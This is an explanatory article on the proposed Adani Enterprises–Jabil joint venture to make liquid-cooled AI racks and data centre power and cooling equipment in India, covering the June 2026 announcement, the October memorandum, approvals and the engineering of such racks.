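# The Adani–Jabil plan to make AI data centre equipment in India

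## The two companies and the June 2026 announcement

On 15 June 2026, Adani Enterprises and Jabil announced that they intended to form an alliance to make AI data centre equipment in India. Adani Enterprises is the flagship company of the Indian conglomerate Adani Group, and Jabil is an American company that makes electronics for other companies to sell. The main product would be the AI rack, a cabinet of AI processors, servers, network switches, power supplies and cooling that works as one machine. The factories would also make transformers, cooling units and other equipment that a data centre needs around its racks. The two companies had no binding contract in June. They still had none in October, when they signed a non-binding memorandum for a 50:50 joint venture, as IANS reported in *Adani Enterprises, Jabil plan to build mega AI, data centre infra platform* (2026).

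### Adani Enterprises

Adani Group, chaired by Gautam Adani, is a family of companies, several of which are publicly listed. According to the profile that Adani Enterprises and Jabil released with their announcement, the group is based in Ahmedabad, in western India, and its businesses include energy, resources, logistics, agriculture, property, public transport, consumer finance and defence.

Within the group, Adani Enterprises builds new infrastructure businesses and later divests them "into separate listed entities", according to the company description it filed with India's stock exchanges alongside the announcement (Adani Enterprises, 2026). It counts Adani Ports, Adani Power, Adani Green Energy, the electricity company Adani Energy Solutions, the gas supplier Adani Total Gas and the food company Adani Wilmar among the results. It is now developing businesses in green hydrogen, airports,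 data centres, roads, copper and petrochemicals. It says they all have "significant scope for value unlocking", meaning it hopes investors will pay more for a business once they can see its worth clearly, often because they can buy it on its own.

A hardware factory would fit the pattern, and Adani's data centre business could buy what it makes. The companies did not discuss in June whether they might eventually list the venture separately, a decision Adani would presumably share with Jabil.

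### Jabil

Jabil is a contract manufacturer, which means it builds products that other companies design or sell, usually in large volumes at thin margins. A company that sells network switches, for example, may own no factory and instead send its designs to a contract manufacturer, which buys the components, solders the circuit boards, assembles and tests the units, and ships them under the customer's brand. Jabil also sells design and engineering help. The company profile in Macrotrends' *Jabil* lists Apple, Cisco, Hewlett-Packard and Nokia Networks among its largest customers, and Indian headline writers have usually identified Jabil by its link to Apple.

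William Morean and James Golden founded Jabil in 1966, according to YCharts' *Jabil, Inc. (JBL)*, and its headquarters are in St. Petersburg, Florida. The company says it has more than 100 sites worldwide, and Morningstar puts its workforce at 140,000.

Jabil's revenue was $29.8 billion in fiscal 2025, which ended on 31 August 2025, up 3.2% from the year before, according to Webull's *Jabil Inc. and Subsidiaries 2025 Form 10-K Annual Report*. In fiscal 2026, revenue rose about 21% to $35.95 billion and earnings came to $1.04 billion, according to Stock Analysis' *Jabil Inc. (JBL)*. Much of the interest in Jabil is now in its sales to AI data centres, but its fiscal 2026 earnings were less than $3 on every $100 of sales. Weiss Ratings, in *Jabil Inc. (JBL) Up 5.4%* (2026), calculated a margin of 2.47% in June and said thin margins were normal for the industry.

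### The customers and the gigawatt

Adani and Jabil named hyperscalers, colocation providers and enterprise data centres as customers for the equipment. Hyperscalers are the few companies, such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, that run very large cloud data centres. Colocation providers rent out data centre space, power and cooling to customers who install their own computers. Enterprise data centres are facilities that an organisation, such as a bank or retailer, runs for its own use.

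Of these customers, a hyperscaler might buy both racks and the electrical equipment that powers them. A colocation provider needs transformers, switchgear and cooling for its building, but its tenants generally own the computers, so a manufacturer would often have to sell AI racks to the tenants instead.

The industry measures the size of an AI data centre by the electrical power it can draw. One gigawatt (GW) is one million kilowatts. Power is a more stable measure than floor area or processor count because each generation of chips packs more computing and heat into the same space, while the grid connection and cooling plant limit what the building can run. The companies cited industry forecasts that India's data centres would reach a combined 5 to 8 GW by 2030.

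A factory with a gigawatt of AI rack capacity produces racks that would together draw a gigawatt once customers had installed them and switched them on. The figure does not describe the factory's own power consumption.

### What the companies announced on 15 June

The announcement was a statement of intent, in which the two companies said they hoped to make a deal but took on no duty to complete it. In the title they "target" a strategic alliance, and in the opening sentence they announce "the intent to form" one. Jatin Jalundhwala, the company secretary of Adani Enterprises, signed the filing to the two main Indian exchanges at 17:55 Indian time, after trading in Mumbai had ended and about an hour before it began in New York.

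The companies' main plan is for "multi-GW of high-density AI Rack manufacturing capacity" in India, to make liquid-cooled racks and the servers, storage and networking systems that go into them. They would use surface mount technology, in which machines place and solder components directly onto circuit boards, and box build, which is the assembly of boards, cables, power supplies and other parts into a finished cabinet.

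The companies also listed power and cooling equipment, including power distribution units, coolant distribution units, transformers, switchgear, bus bars (the heavy metal conductors that carry current through a building) and other systems for removing heat. This covers both what the industry calls "white space", the floor that holds the computers, and "grey space", the rooms with the power and cooling plant that serves them. A customer could then buy everything from one supplier. For the power and cooling equipment, Jabil would draw on two companies it has acquired, Hanley Energy Group for power management and Mikros Technologies for cooling.

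The companies estimated that the global market for this equipment would exceed $3 trillion over the next seven years because of investment in AI computing.

To explain why they chose India, the companies cited the growth forecasts and the more than $50 billion that global hyperscalers plan to spend there on data centres, cloud services and AI. They argued that India's privacy law, the Digital Personal Data Protection Act, and the country's concern for data sovereignty were raising demand for Indian-made hardware. They also said that the 2026 Union Budget's tax holiday for data centres, which runs until 2047, "significantly enhances" the competitiveness of Indian factories in export markets. They presented the alliance as a complement to Adani Group's $100 billion data centre programme.

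The companies emphasize exports throughout the announcement. They want India to become "a premier hub for AI hardware export" and to go from importing digital infrastructure to being a dominant manufacturer and exporter of AI hardware. They also expect the venture to create thousands of highly skilled engineering jobs and make global supply chains more resilient. They do not quantify the exports or say when the jobs would be created.

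Gautam Adani described the alliance in grander terms than Jabil's chief executive, Mike Dastoor. Adani called it "a decisive step in building India's complete AI infrastructure stack" and spoke of an "Intelligence Revolution" more profound than any previous industrial revolution. Dastoor called it a "collaboration" and "another step forward" in serving customers. He expected the two companies to deliver "down to the rack level" for customers in India and abroad, and praised India's workforce and business environment.

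The release ended with a legal warning of the kind that American listed companies attach to statements about the future. The risks it listed included "the possibility of not being able to satisfactorily negotiate and execute a binding agreement". This wording is standard, but it also matched the companies' situation, since they wrote elsewhere in the release that they were still working on the operating framework and the formal documents.

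### What they left out

For a plan of this size the companies gave few particulars. A reader who wanted to judge it in June would have had to do without the following:

- A site. The companies named India, but no state, city or plot of land.
- The investment. Abhirami G, reporting for Reuters on the day, noted that the companies had disclosed no financial details. The $100 billion in the release is the cost of Adani's data centre programme and has no bearing on the price of the factories.
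- Ownership. There was no split between the partners, and it was not even clear which Adani company would take part: the title has Adani Enterprises as the partner, the first sentence Adani Group.
- Customers by name. Adani and Jabil described the types of buyer they hope for and announced no order from any of them. They did not say whose AI processors would go into the racks, either.
- A start date, whether for construction or for production. The years that do appear (2030, 2035 and 2047) belong to a market forecast, to Adani's data centre programme and to the tax holiday.
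- The amount of capacity, and the period over which to count it. "Multi-GW" could be two gigawatts or ten. Nor did the companies say whether they meant output per year. A plant that makes 2 GW of racks every year would have equipped 10 GW of data centres after five years; a plant that makes 2 GW over those five years would have equipped a fifth as much.

The companies also cited no source for the $3 trillion.

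### How the press reported it

Much of the coverage made the deal sound further along than it was. The plainest case is a summary at the top of New Kerala's *Adani and Jabil Partner to Build AI Data Centre Manufacturing Hub* (2026), where the two companies "have formed a strategic alliance". The trade publication w.media ran the headline *Adani and Jabil form strategic partnership to develop AI infrastructure in India* (2026)|

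 above a first sentence in which the companies had only "announced the intent" to form one.

Other editors chose phrases that commit to less but leave a similar impression. The most common was "joins hands", used in the headlines of DSIJ's *Adani Group Company Joins Hands With Jabil* (2026) and Republic World's *Apple Supplier Jabil Joins Hands With Adani*, although the Republic World reporter also wrote of a "proposed alliance" and mentioned the missing financial details. In Financial Express' *Adani, US firm join hands for AI infra* (2026), the companies "will form an alliance", which presents an intention as a commitment. Abhirami G wrote that they had "announced a partnership", and Free Press Journal that they had "announced a strategic alliance". Both phrases are defensible on a quick reading, but they omit the word "intent".

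Some reports written for people who trade the shares kept the release's wording. Angel One's *Adani Enterprises Share Price in Focus* (2026) opens with the company's "intention to form" an alliance, and Business Today (2026) also used the release's wording a week later.

The companies are partly responsible for the confusion. After the careful title and first sentence, they described the alliance in the present tense, as something that already "integrates" the partners' strengths and "encompasses" a full range of equipment. Gautam Adani spoke of "our alliance with Jabil". An editor who skipped the opening and the legal warning could easily have concluded that the deal was done.

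### How the shares moved

Indian investors could first react on Tuesday 16 June. Angel One reported Adani Enterprises up 0.90% at Rs 2,968.90 at 11:20 that morning. DSIJ, which gave no time, reported it up 1.69% at Rs 2,992.20, with the Nifty 50, the main index of large Indian companies, up 0.49%. On the higher reading, the shares beat the index by about 1.2 percentage points, a small move for this stock. Business Today reported on 23 June that it had gained almost 35% in six months, an average of more than 1% a week, and had touched a one-year high of Rs 3,091.70 before slipping back.

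Jabil's share price is harder to interpret. The company's quarterly results were due two days after the announcement, so the price changes that week do not clearly show what investors thought the Indian plan was worth to Jabil. The shares closed at a record $384.82 on Friday 12 June, the last session before the announcement, according to Macrotrends. They rose as high as $398.89 on Monday, according to Weiss Ratings, but RTTNews reported a Tuesday close of $375.51, which is 2.4% below Friday's. On Wednesday Jabil published its results and raised its profit forecast for the year, and the shares rose by more than 10% in morning trading, as Tripathy and Somasundaram reported in *Electronics firm Jabil raises annual profit forecast on strong data center demand* (2026).

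## From statement of intent to proposed joint venture

Dastoor discussed the Indian plan with stock market analysts on the morning that Jabil published those results. He raised it himself at the end of his prepared remarks, and said three times during the call that the companies had no "definitive framework" yet, according to LSEG's transcript, *Q3 2026 Jabil Inc Earnings Call* (2026). Four months later the companies signed a memorandum, but they still had no definitive agreement. How far the deal has moved depends on what a company would lose by withdrawing under each kind of document.

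### What a company owes if it walks away

A company that abandons a statement of intent like the one in June owes its partner nothing, since neither has promised anything. But securities law in both India and the United States forbids companies to mislead investors, so a company cannot safely announce an intention it does not hold. Lawyers also add paragraphs of warnings to announcements of real intentions.

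A memorandum of understanding (MoU) is a signed outline of a proposed deal. Courts look at its wording rather than its name to decide whether it is binding, so two companies can write one that binds them. Most prefer not to, and Adani Enterprises and Jabil call theirs non-binding. The Indian Contract Act of 1872 also makes an agreement void if its meaning cannot be made certain, so an outline that did not settle the money and the duties would be hard to enforce in India even if it didn't say it was non-binding.

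A company that walks away from a non-binding memorandum owes nothing for the lost deal. But lawyers often include a few binding clauses, such as a promise to keep the other side's secrets or to negotiate with nobody else for a few months, and a company that breaks one may be liable. Press accounts of the October memorandum mention no such clauses, though companies seldom disclose them.

A definitive agreement is the binding contract that sets ownership, finances, duties and exit terms. For a joint venture it is usually a shareholders' agreement, with contracts for supply and technology attached. If a company signed one and then refused to go ahead, it would be in breach, and its partner could claim compensation or ask a court or arbitrators to order it to perform. Normally, either side can leave without paying only if a condition listed in the contract, such as a regulator's approval, remains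 unmet at the deadline through nobody's fault.

An operating joint venture is a company with staff, machines, customers and debts. A partner that wants to leave must find a buyer for its shares, often after offering them to the other partner, or persuade that partner to close the business. It may still owe capital it promised or have to honour loans it guaranteed. If ownership is equal, neither partner can outvote the other, so the contract has to provide a way to break a deadlock, for example by letting one partner name a price at which the other must either buy or sell.

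Adani Enterprises and Jabil have reached the memorandum stage. Either company could still abandon the planned factories without compensating the other for losing them.

### What Jabil has said about timing

In June, Adani Enterprises had no agreement to report. It sent the announcement to the stock exchanges under the subject line "Submission of Media Release" and asked them to take it on record. But the two companies put their remark about formal documents under a heading containing the phrase "transition to final documentation", which suggested that a contract might come fairly soon.

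On the call two days later, Dastoor said he was "really excited" about the idea and that the potential "could be huge". He cautioned that it was early days, that Jabil saw the venture as a longer-term opportunity, and that fiscal 2028 was "the more realistic starting point for meaningful contributions" if the partnership developed as expected. He would not discuss financial terms, and told an analyst who asked about funding that the companies had not yet worked out the structure or the capital.

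Jabil's fiscal 2028 runs from 1 September 2027 to 31 August 2028. Dastoor's word "meaningful" is vaguer, but his other remarks on the call give some idea of how much revenue he considers material. Jabil had just won its third hyperscale customer. According to LSEG, Dastoor expected a couple of hundred million dollars of revenue from that customer in fiscal 2027, which he did not consider very material, and $1 billion or more in fiscal 2028, which he did. If he judges the Indian venture by the same standard, he probably means revenue closer to $1 billion than to a couple of hundred million.

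Dastoor spoke of "contributions", which may not mean revenue, and he did so before the companies had announced a 50:50 split. Under accounting rules, partners that share control of a company equally generally each report their share of its profit but don't include its sales in their own. If Jabil reports the venture this way, even large sales could add rather little to Jabil's published figures, because contract manufacturers earn low margins.

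Dastoor named construction as the main constraint, because the venture would need "a decent chunk of capacity". His comments about Jabil's new plant in North Carolina allow a rough check of the date. Asked about spare land beside the plant, he said Jabil was looking at existing buildings to avoid another 12 to 18 months of construction. He expected the plant to start around the end of the fiscal year, in August, and to reach full production in January.

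An Indian factory that followed the same pattern would take 12 to 18 months to build and about four more to reach full production. To be at full production by the end of fiscal 2028, it would have had to start construction by the end of October 2026 on the slower schedule, or would have to start by the end of April 2027 on the faster one. The companies signed their non-binding memorandum in mid-October 2026 and had not named a site. Construction in India may go faster or slower than in North Carolina, and using an existing building would save a year or more. Still, Dastoor's date now looks like the early end of the range, and any contribution in fiscal 2028 would probably come in the last months of that year.

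If Dastoor's June timetable is right, Jabil's forecast for fiscal 2027, issued on 30 September, does not depend on the venture. Fiscal 2028 begins on 1 September 2027. Jabil expects fiscal 2027 revenue of $44.5 billion, about 24% more than in fiscal 2026. Dastoor attributed the outlook to strong AI demand and growth in other businesses, including automotive, healthcare, energy infrastructure and defence, according to Reuters' *Jabil forecasts full-year results above estimates on AI data center demand*.

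India matters to Jabil's nearer-term growth because of the company's existing operations there. Dastoor told analysts in June that Jabil had almost doubled its Indian revenue in a year, partly because of demand for networking equipment, and that it was adding capacity in the country. When Jabil executives talk about expansion in India, listeners could easily confuse this existing business with the Adani venture.

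### What changed in October

On 13 October, 120 days after the first announcement, Adani Enterprises and Jabil said they had signed the non-binding memorandum. The table compares the June release with the October terms reported by IANS, VCCircle's *Apple supplier Jabil, Adani sign pact for AI data centre equipment venture* (2026; a Reuters story) and Evertiq's *Jabil and Adani plan 50:50 joint venture for AI hardware in India* (2026).

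| | June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Strategic alliance | Joint venture |
| Adani partner | Adani Enterprises in the title, Adani Group in the text | Adani Enterprises |
| Ownership | Not given | 50:50 |
| Legal status | Intent to form an alliance | Signed, non-binding memorandum |
| Still to come | Operating framework and formal documents | Definitive agreements, approvals, customary conditions |
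| Work | Manufacturing and integration, "design-to-deployment" | Manufacturing, assembly, installation and commissioning |
| Rack capacity | Multi-gigawatt | Multi-gigawatt |
| Markets | India as a "premier hub" for exports | Indian demand, with support for exports |
| Site, investment, named customers, start date | Not given | Not given |

The main news is the equal ownership split. It establishes which Adani company would take part and means Jabil would not merely license its designs or run a factory for a fee. It also leaves more to negotiate than if one side held a majority, because two equal owners need to agree on who appoints the chief executive, who approves the budget and what happens when they disagree.

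The partners also need to agree on how the venture will set prices for customers connected to either of them, ideally in the definitive agreement. If Adani's data centre business bought racks from the venture at a discount, Adani would lose half of the discount as part-owner of the factory but benefit from the lower price as owner of the data centre. Jabil would bear its share of the discount without that benefit.

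"Installation and commissioning", which means setting up the equipment at the customer's building and testing it before use, is more specific than June's "design-to-deployment". The companies would have to keep engineers at customers' sites as well as in the factory. IANS's October phrase, "manufacture and assemble", also describes the factory more plainly than June's "deep-tech manufacturing", since much of the work on an AI rack is putting together parts made by other companies.

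Gautam Adani's language also became more careful. He spoke of a "decisive step" in June but a "strategic step" in October, when he called the alliance "our proposed joint venture with Jabil". Dastoor's wording changed less. Part of his October statement, on India's growing importance for domestic and global AI infrastructure demand, repeats word for word what he told analysts on 17 June.

The October accounts put less emphasis on exports than the June release did. According to IANS, the factories would serve domestic demand and "support exports". The summary at the top of Odisha Diary's *Adani Enterprises, Jabil Sign MoU for 50:50 Data Centre Hardware Joint Venture* (2026) also presents the venture as a way to serve India's growing data centre demand.

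The accounts by IANS, VCCircle and Evertiq omit several of the companies' June arguments, including the tax holiday until 2047, the privacy law and the thousands of engineering jobs. Journalists shorten press releases, so this is weak evidence that the companies have abandoned any of them. The accounts still include the $3 trillion market estimate and the forecast of 5 to 8 GW of Indian data centres.

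VCCircle reported that the memorandum "formalizes" the June announcement. That is accurate in the sense that the companies have now put their plan in a signed document, but the document does not commit them to the venture. In June they said they were working on final documents, which suggested faster progress than they have made, since four months later they signed a preliminary one. Negotiations over a large joint venture often take longer than that, so the delay is not a sign of trouble.

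Jabil has signed memoranda in India before, and at least one led to a factory decision. It signed one with the state of Tamil Nadu in September 2024 and another two months later with the state of Gujarat, where Adani Group has its headquarters. Jabil described the Gujarat memorandum as a non-binding agreement that would let it explore expansion. It later announced that it would open a factory in Gujarat, its second in India, under that memorandum. In the same announcement, Jabil presented a further memorandum on photonics (technology that carries data as light).

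This shows that Jabil does not use such documents only for publicity, but it is weaker evidence about whether a 50:50 venture will go ahead. A state government can offer help with land, permits and incentives, but Jabil alone decides whether to build. With Adani, two boards have to approve the same contract, and either can stop the project, as partners in some earlier Indian ventures did before production began.

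### Which approvals the venture would need

The companies said in October that the venture was subject to "applicable approvals" and customary conditions. Such conditions usually include that each board has authorised the deal and that nothing has badly damaged either business since signing. The approvals needed depend on how the partners set up the company and where they build, but the general rules are fairly clear.

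Foreign ownership should be the easy part of setting up the joint venture. India lets a foreign company own up to 100% of a manufacturing business under the "automatic route", without prior government approval. The new company reports the investment to the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank, within 30 days of issuing the shares. A stricter 2020 rule requires government approval for investors from countries that share a land border with India. It has slowed electronics ventures with Chinese partners, but Jabil is American.

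It is less certain whether the venture will need competition clearance. The Competition Commission of India reviews mergers, acquisitions and some joint ventures above certain sizes. A newly created company with no assets or sales often falls outside the filing rules, but one that takes over existing factories or contracts from its parents may have to file. Since September 2024, a deal worth more than 20 billion rupees can also require a filing. If the partners have to file, rules that took effect that month give the commission 30 calendar days to form a first view and 150 days to finish. Most cases end in the first phase, though requests for more information can prolong it.

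Adani Enterprises may also need shareholder approval. Listed Indian companies must get it for large transactions with related parties, which generally include their own joint ventures. Large loans from Adani Enterprises to the new company could therefore require a vote, which takes about a month to arrange.

The factory would need permits from the state where it is built. The state pollution control board has to consent before construction and again before production, and other state authorities check the building plans and worker safety. Approval times vary by state and site. Building on an industrial estate that already has power, water and environmental clearance can save months.

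Approvals for the company itself might take a few weeks to about five months after the partners sign a definitive agreement, and some permit work could happen at the same time. Regulators therefore seem less likely to delay the venture than the negotiations or the construction, which Dastoor called the main constraint.

### After the memorandum

The venture was still a plan in December, when CFi.CN's stock commentary *AI需求井喷下Jabil印度布局加速 分析师集体看涨65%* (2026) described it as a company that Jabil and Adani Enterprises intended to set up. The commentary mentions no contract, approval or site.

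A binding agreement should appear in regulatory filings. India's listing rules require companies to disclose material agreements, usually within 12 hours when the event originates inside the company. In the United States, a listed company has four business days to report a "material definitive agreement" outside its ordinary business on Form 8-K. The American rule covers only agreements with enforceable rights or obligations, so a non-binding memorandum does not have to be reported under it. Jabil could still decide that its share of the venture was too small to be material, in which case the Indian filing would be the one to look for.

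According to CFi.CN, Jabil publishes its next quarterly results on 16 December. Analysts can then ask Dastoor whether he still expects the venture to contribute in fiscal 2028.

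## What the factories would make

Adani and Jabil put the AI rack first in both their June and October product lists, and it would be the hardest item to build. Most of the other products go inside the rack or supply it with power and cooling.

The companies have not said whose rack they would make. One well-documented current rack is the Vera Rubin NVL72 from NVIDIA, the American company that designs the most widely used AI processors. NVIDIA expected to sell $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in its third quarter, about a fifth of its data centre revenue, according to *Nvidia expects to sell $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in Q3* in Tom's Hardware. A hyperscaler that designs its own processors, such as Google or Amazon, would want a different rack, but a factory would build it in much the same way.

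### A current AI rack

NVIDIA lists 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 Vera CPUs in each rack. The GPUs (graphics processing units) do most of the AI calculations, and the CPUs run the general software and feed data to the GPUs. The Taiwanese manufacturer GIGABYTE sells a version that is 2.3 metres tall, 60 centimetres wide and 1.2 metres deep, according to its *AI DLC Rack NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72*. It holds 18 compute trays, which are flat servers that slide in like drawers, and nine trays of switches that connect the GPUs to each other. Each compute tray has four GPUs and two CPUs, according to ServerNews' *Supermicro начала поставки NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 с CDU на 1,8 МВт* (2026).

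NVIDIA does not publish the rack's power draw, according to the cloud company Spheron. Spheron traces the figures in circulation, 190 kW in a lower-power setting and 230 kW in a higher one, to a single analyst, Ming-Chi Kuo. A rack of ordinary servers might draw 10 kW. GIGABYTE's parts list is consistent with Kuo's figures. The bus bar in its rack carries up to 5,000 amps at 54 volts, or 270 kW, so a draw of 230 kW would leave about 15% of that capacity unused.

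On 12 October, the day before Adani and Jabil announced their memorandum, NVIDIA gave the designs of the rack and its compute trays to the Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares data centre hardware designs. The accompanying specification covers power, liquid cooling and maintenance connections for 250 kW racks, as the Chinese trade publication 电子产品世界 reported in *NVIDIA 在 OCP 开放 Vera Rubin 机架设计* (2026). Shared designs should make it easier for a new Indian factory to build parts that fit, though they help its competitors just as much.

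### From circuit board to finished rack

Production starts with surface mount technology. A machine spreads solder paste through a stencil onto a bare circuit board, a second machine places the components on the paste, and an oven melts the solder. Technicians then check the joints with cameras and X-rays. According to the transcript of its September 2025 investor briefing, Jabil has more than 400 surface mount lines worldwide and several thousand of its own inspection cameras that use AI to find faults (Jabil, 2025). The lines serve all its businesses, including cars and medical devices.

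The Indian factories might not solder the most valuable chips in an NVIDIA rack, because NVIDIA has generally supplied its rack processors already mounted on boards that other manufacturers build for it. In that case, the Indian factories would solder components onto the simpler surrounding boards, which handle jobs such as networking, storage and power control.

The next stage is box build. Workers fix the boards into a metal tray and add drives and network cards. They clamp a cold plate, a metal block with coolant running through it, onto each processor. The clamp must press evenly, or part of the chip can overheat. Workers then load the tray's basic software and test the tray by itself.

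At the back of the rack, each compute tray connects to the bus bar for electricity, to pipes for coolant, and to cable cartridges, which are ready-made bundles of copper cable that link the GPUs to the switches. The main reason for packing 72 GPUs into one rack is that these cables must be short. At the speeds NVIDIA uses, a signal fades within a metre or two of copper, and optical links reach further but cost more and use more power.

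Before the coolant goes in, technicians flush the pipes, because a loose particle could block a channel in a cold plate. They fill the system with pressurised gas and check for a pressure drop, which would indicate a leak, then repeat the check with liquid. A leak found at this point takes some hours to fix, but one in a customer's building could destroy electronics worth far more than the pipe.

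The whole rack then runs at full load, often for a day or more, to expose weak parts and bad connections. The factory needs much of the power and cooling of a data centre for this test. Fifty racks on test at 230 kW each would draw 11.5 MW, not counting the pumps and fans, so an Indian plant would need a large grid connection and a cooling system. Matt Crowley, who runs Jabil's AI infrastructure business, told investors at the Jabil briefing that the company was refitting factories across the United States to build liquid-cooled equipment.

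The rack is also hard to ship because it weighs about 1.8 tonnes and is fragile enough to need special transport, according to ServerNews' *Фото дня* (2026), a report on Microsoft's first deliveries in August. Based on GIGABYTE's dimensions, the rack puts 2.5 tonnes on each square metre of floor, more than many older raised floors can bear. At the customer's site, technicians connect power, coolant and network cables and test the rack again.

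### Why air is not enough

Almost all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat, so a rack that draws 230 kW gives off about 230 kW of heat. Removing that heat with fans would require moving an impractical amount of air.

If air or water warms by 15°C as it passes through the rack, a cubic metre of air carries away about 18 kilojoules of heat, and a litre of water about 63. Removing 230 kilojoules every second would therefore take nearly 13 cubic metres of air a second, or less than four litres of water. The air would have to enter at about 33 km/h across the entire front of the rack and move several times faster inside, because the trays fill most of the space.

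The heat also comes from a very small area. The rack uses 3.2 kW per GPU, including a share for the other parts, about as much as a large electric kettle. An air-cooled chip needs a tall block of metal fins to spread its heat, and trays less than five centimetres high have no room for one.

### From the grid to the chip

Electricity usually reaches a large data centre at tens or hundreds of thousands of volts. A transformer lowers the voltage, and switchgear, which consists of switches and circuit breakers, distributes the power around the site and cuts off any section with a fault. More transformers then lower the voltage again, to 415 volts in India, and more switchgear divides the power among the parts of the building. If the supply fails, uninterruptible power supplies (UPS), which contain batteries, keep the computers running for the seconds or minutes before backup generators start.

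All of this is in the grey space or in a yard outside. The power distribution unit, which splits the supply among rows of racks, may be in the grey space or the white space. Cables or overhead bus bars carry the power from there to the racks.

Inside the rack, power shelves convert the building's alternating current into direct current at 54 volts. A second kind of bus bar, a thick copper strip down the back of the rack, carries this current to the trays, where small converters beside each processor lower the voltage to about one volt.

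Power is voltage multiplied by current, so a lower voltage needs more current to deliver the same power. Delivering 230 kW takes about 320 amps in each of three cables at 415 volts, about 4,300 amps at 54 volts, and 230,000 amps at one volt. The heat wasted in a conductor rises with the square of the current, so engineers leave the lowest voltages until last, and the one-volt stage can be only centimetres long.

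The GIGABYTE rack has four power shelves of 110 kW each. If one fails, the other three can still supply 330 kW, enough to keep the rack working. The power supply must also handle sudden swings in demand, because the processors in an AI system often calculate at the same moment and then wait for data together. NVIDIA softens those swings before they reach the rest of the building by using capacitors in the rack that store a little energy and release it quickly.

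Some of this equipment may change before an Indian factory opens. NVIDIA announced in 2025 that it planned to move later racks to 800-volt direct current, starting in 2027. A given current carries about 15 times as much power at 800 volts as at 54 volts. If the venture contributes to Jabil's results in fiscal 2028, as Dastoor hoped in June, it could be making power shelves and bus bars quite different from those in a Vera Rubin rack.

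### From the chip to the outside air

Coolant in the cold plate absorbs heat from the chip and carries it to a coolant distribution unit (CDU). The CDU's pumps move the coolant through a heat exchanger, where it passes its heat to the building's water without mixing with it. The two stay separate because building water can cause corrosion or carry dirt that could block the cold plate's narrow channels.

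A CDU may sit inside a rack, at the end of a row or in a separate plant room, so it belongs in the white space at some sites and the grey space at others. ServerNews reported that the American server company Supermicro offers a 1.8-megawatt unit with its Vera Rubin racks. On Kuo's estimates, one unit would serve seven to nine racks. For buildings without suitable water pipes, Supermicro also lists a "sidecar", a cabinet that stands beside the rack and releases the heat into the room, where the building's air conditioning has to remove it.

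In most large AI sites, the building's water carries the heat outdoors. The simplest way to cool the water is with a dry cooler, which works like a car radiator with fans. A chiller, a large refrigeration machine, can make the water colder but uses much more electricity. NVIDIA designed its racks to accept liquid at up to 45°C so that data centres could use dry coolers and save more of their power for computing.

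Dry coolers work less well in parts of India because they can cool water only to a few degrees above the air temperature, and spring afternoons in Ahmedabad often pass 40°C. A data centre there would probably need water sprays or chillers for part of the year. Indian buyers may therefore want more cooling equipment for each rack than buyers in cooler countries, which would help a local factory that can make it.

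### What Jabil already makes, and where

Dastoor told analysts in June that the Indian venture would need no new type of manufacturing. He said Jabil had been making racks, servers, storage and power equipment "for the last 3, 4 years" and that the difference would be the scale. Statements he and his colleagues made to investors in June and in September 2025 broadly support this, although most of the production they described is in the United States. The table combines the LSEG transcript of the June call with the September briefing.

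| Equipment | Usual place in a data centre | Jabil's production |
|---|---|---|
| AI racks and servers | White space | United States, with a new plant in North Carolina |
| Equipment for its second hyperscale customer | White space | Mexico |
| Network switches | White space | India, where it is expanding |
| Power distribution units | White or grey space | United States |
| Switchgear | Grey space | Memphis, Tennessee |
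| Transformers | Grey space or outdoors | United States |
| Heat exchangers | White or grey space | Memphis, Tennessee |
| Chillers | Grey space or outdoors | Planned in September 2025 for Salt Lake City, Utah |

When Dastoor mentioned "all the switch gear that we're building in India" in the June transcript, he almost certainly meant switches that carry data, because he was answering a question about networking. The electrical switchgear he described was in Memphis.

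Jabil's experience in India therefore covers one important part of the plan, since network switches need both circuit board assembly and box build. The venture would have to bring over the other capabilities it needs, including people who know how to leak-test a rack or wind a transformer. Jabil did something similar when it moved production of consumer products from China to Mexico, but a liquid-cooled rack is more delicate than most of those products.

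Part of Jabil's cooling expertise comes from Mikros Technologies, a New Hampshire company it bought in October 2024 that had worked on removing heat for more than 30 years. Mikros designs cold plates with very fine channels, which put more metal in contact with the coolant. The plates can remove over a kilowatt per square centimetre, according to Jabil (2024). A GPU made of two large chips has a surface of about 16 square centimetres. If it gave off 2 kW, the average would be about 125 watts per square centimetre, roughly an eighth of the capacity Jabil reports. The spare capacity is useful because some spots on a chip run much hotter than the average, and because each generation of chips has tended to use more power.

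Buying Mikros gave Jabil a design for the cold plate, the part that touches the chip. The purchase seems to have added little manufacturing capacity, since Mikros's chief executive, Drew Matter, said the company could "now scale" its technology. Jabil may not be able to put its plates in every rack, because the company that designs a rack usually chooses or approves the cold plates.

Hanley Energy Group was a much larger business. Jabil completed the purchase on 2 January 2026 for about $725 million in cash, plus up to $58 million if Hanley met revenue targets, according to Evertiq's *Jabil acquires Hanley Energy Group* (2026). Hanley had about 850 staff at 13 locations, with headquarters in Stamullen, Ireland, and Ashburn, Virginia, which is in the world's largest cluster of data centres. It designs, supplies, installs and commissions the power systems between the grid and the rack. Adani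 and Jabil plan to offer the same service in India, but most of Hanley's engineers are far away, so the venture would have to train its own.

Hanley also earns better margins than Jabil's main business. I-Connect007's *Jabil Announces Definitive Agreement to Acquire Hanley Energy Group* (2025) gives projected first-year revenue of $350 million to $400 million and a profit margin in the mid-to-high teens before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation. The Jabil segment that includes AI racks reported a core operating margin of 6.1% in the quarter before the June call. Only the second figure counts depreciation as a cost, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that Jabil has a good reason to sell power equipment alongside racks.

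It is less clear who would own the designs. Dastoor told analysts in June that Jabil wanted to avoid the "product ownership and IP risk" of companies that sell equipment under their own names. Such companies pay to develop their products and are responsible for any faults. The venture would take on the same risk if it sold its own transformers and cooling units to any data centre. Jabil could limit the risk by building only to customers' designs, as it does in most of its business, but the venture would then have less to offer smaller buyers that have no designs of their own.

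### The chips and memory it would have to buy

In June, Adani Enterprises and Jabil promised customers a "single-source solution" for hardware, from design to deployment. Their product lists do not include AI processors or their accompanying memory, which account for most of a rack's cost.

NVIDIA designs the Rubin GPU and the Vera CPU, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes the chips. TSMC also makes most of the AI processors from AMD, Google, Amazon and other companies. Each GPU also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips placed right beside the processor so that data can reach it quickly. Only SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make HBM in large volumes. According to Hashrate Index, a Vera Rubin rack has 20.7 terabytes of HBM and 54 terabytes of LPDDR5X, a type of memory that phones also use.

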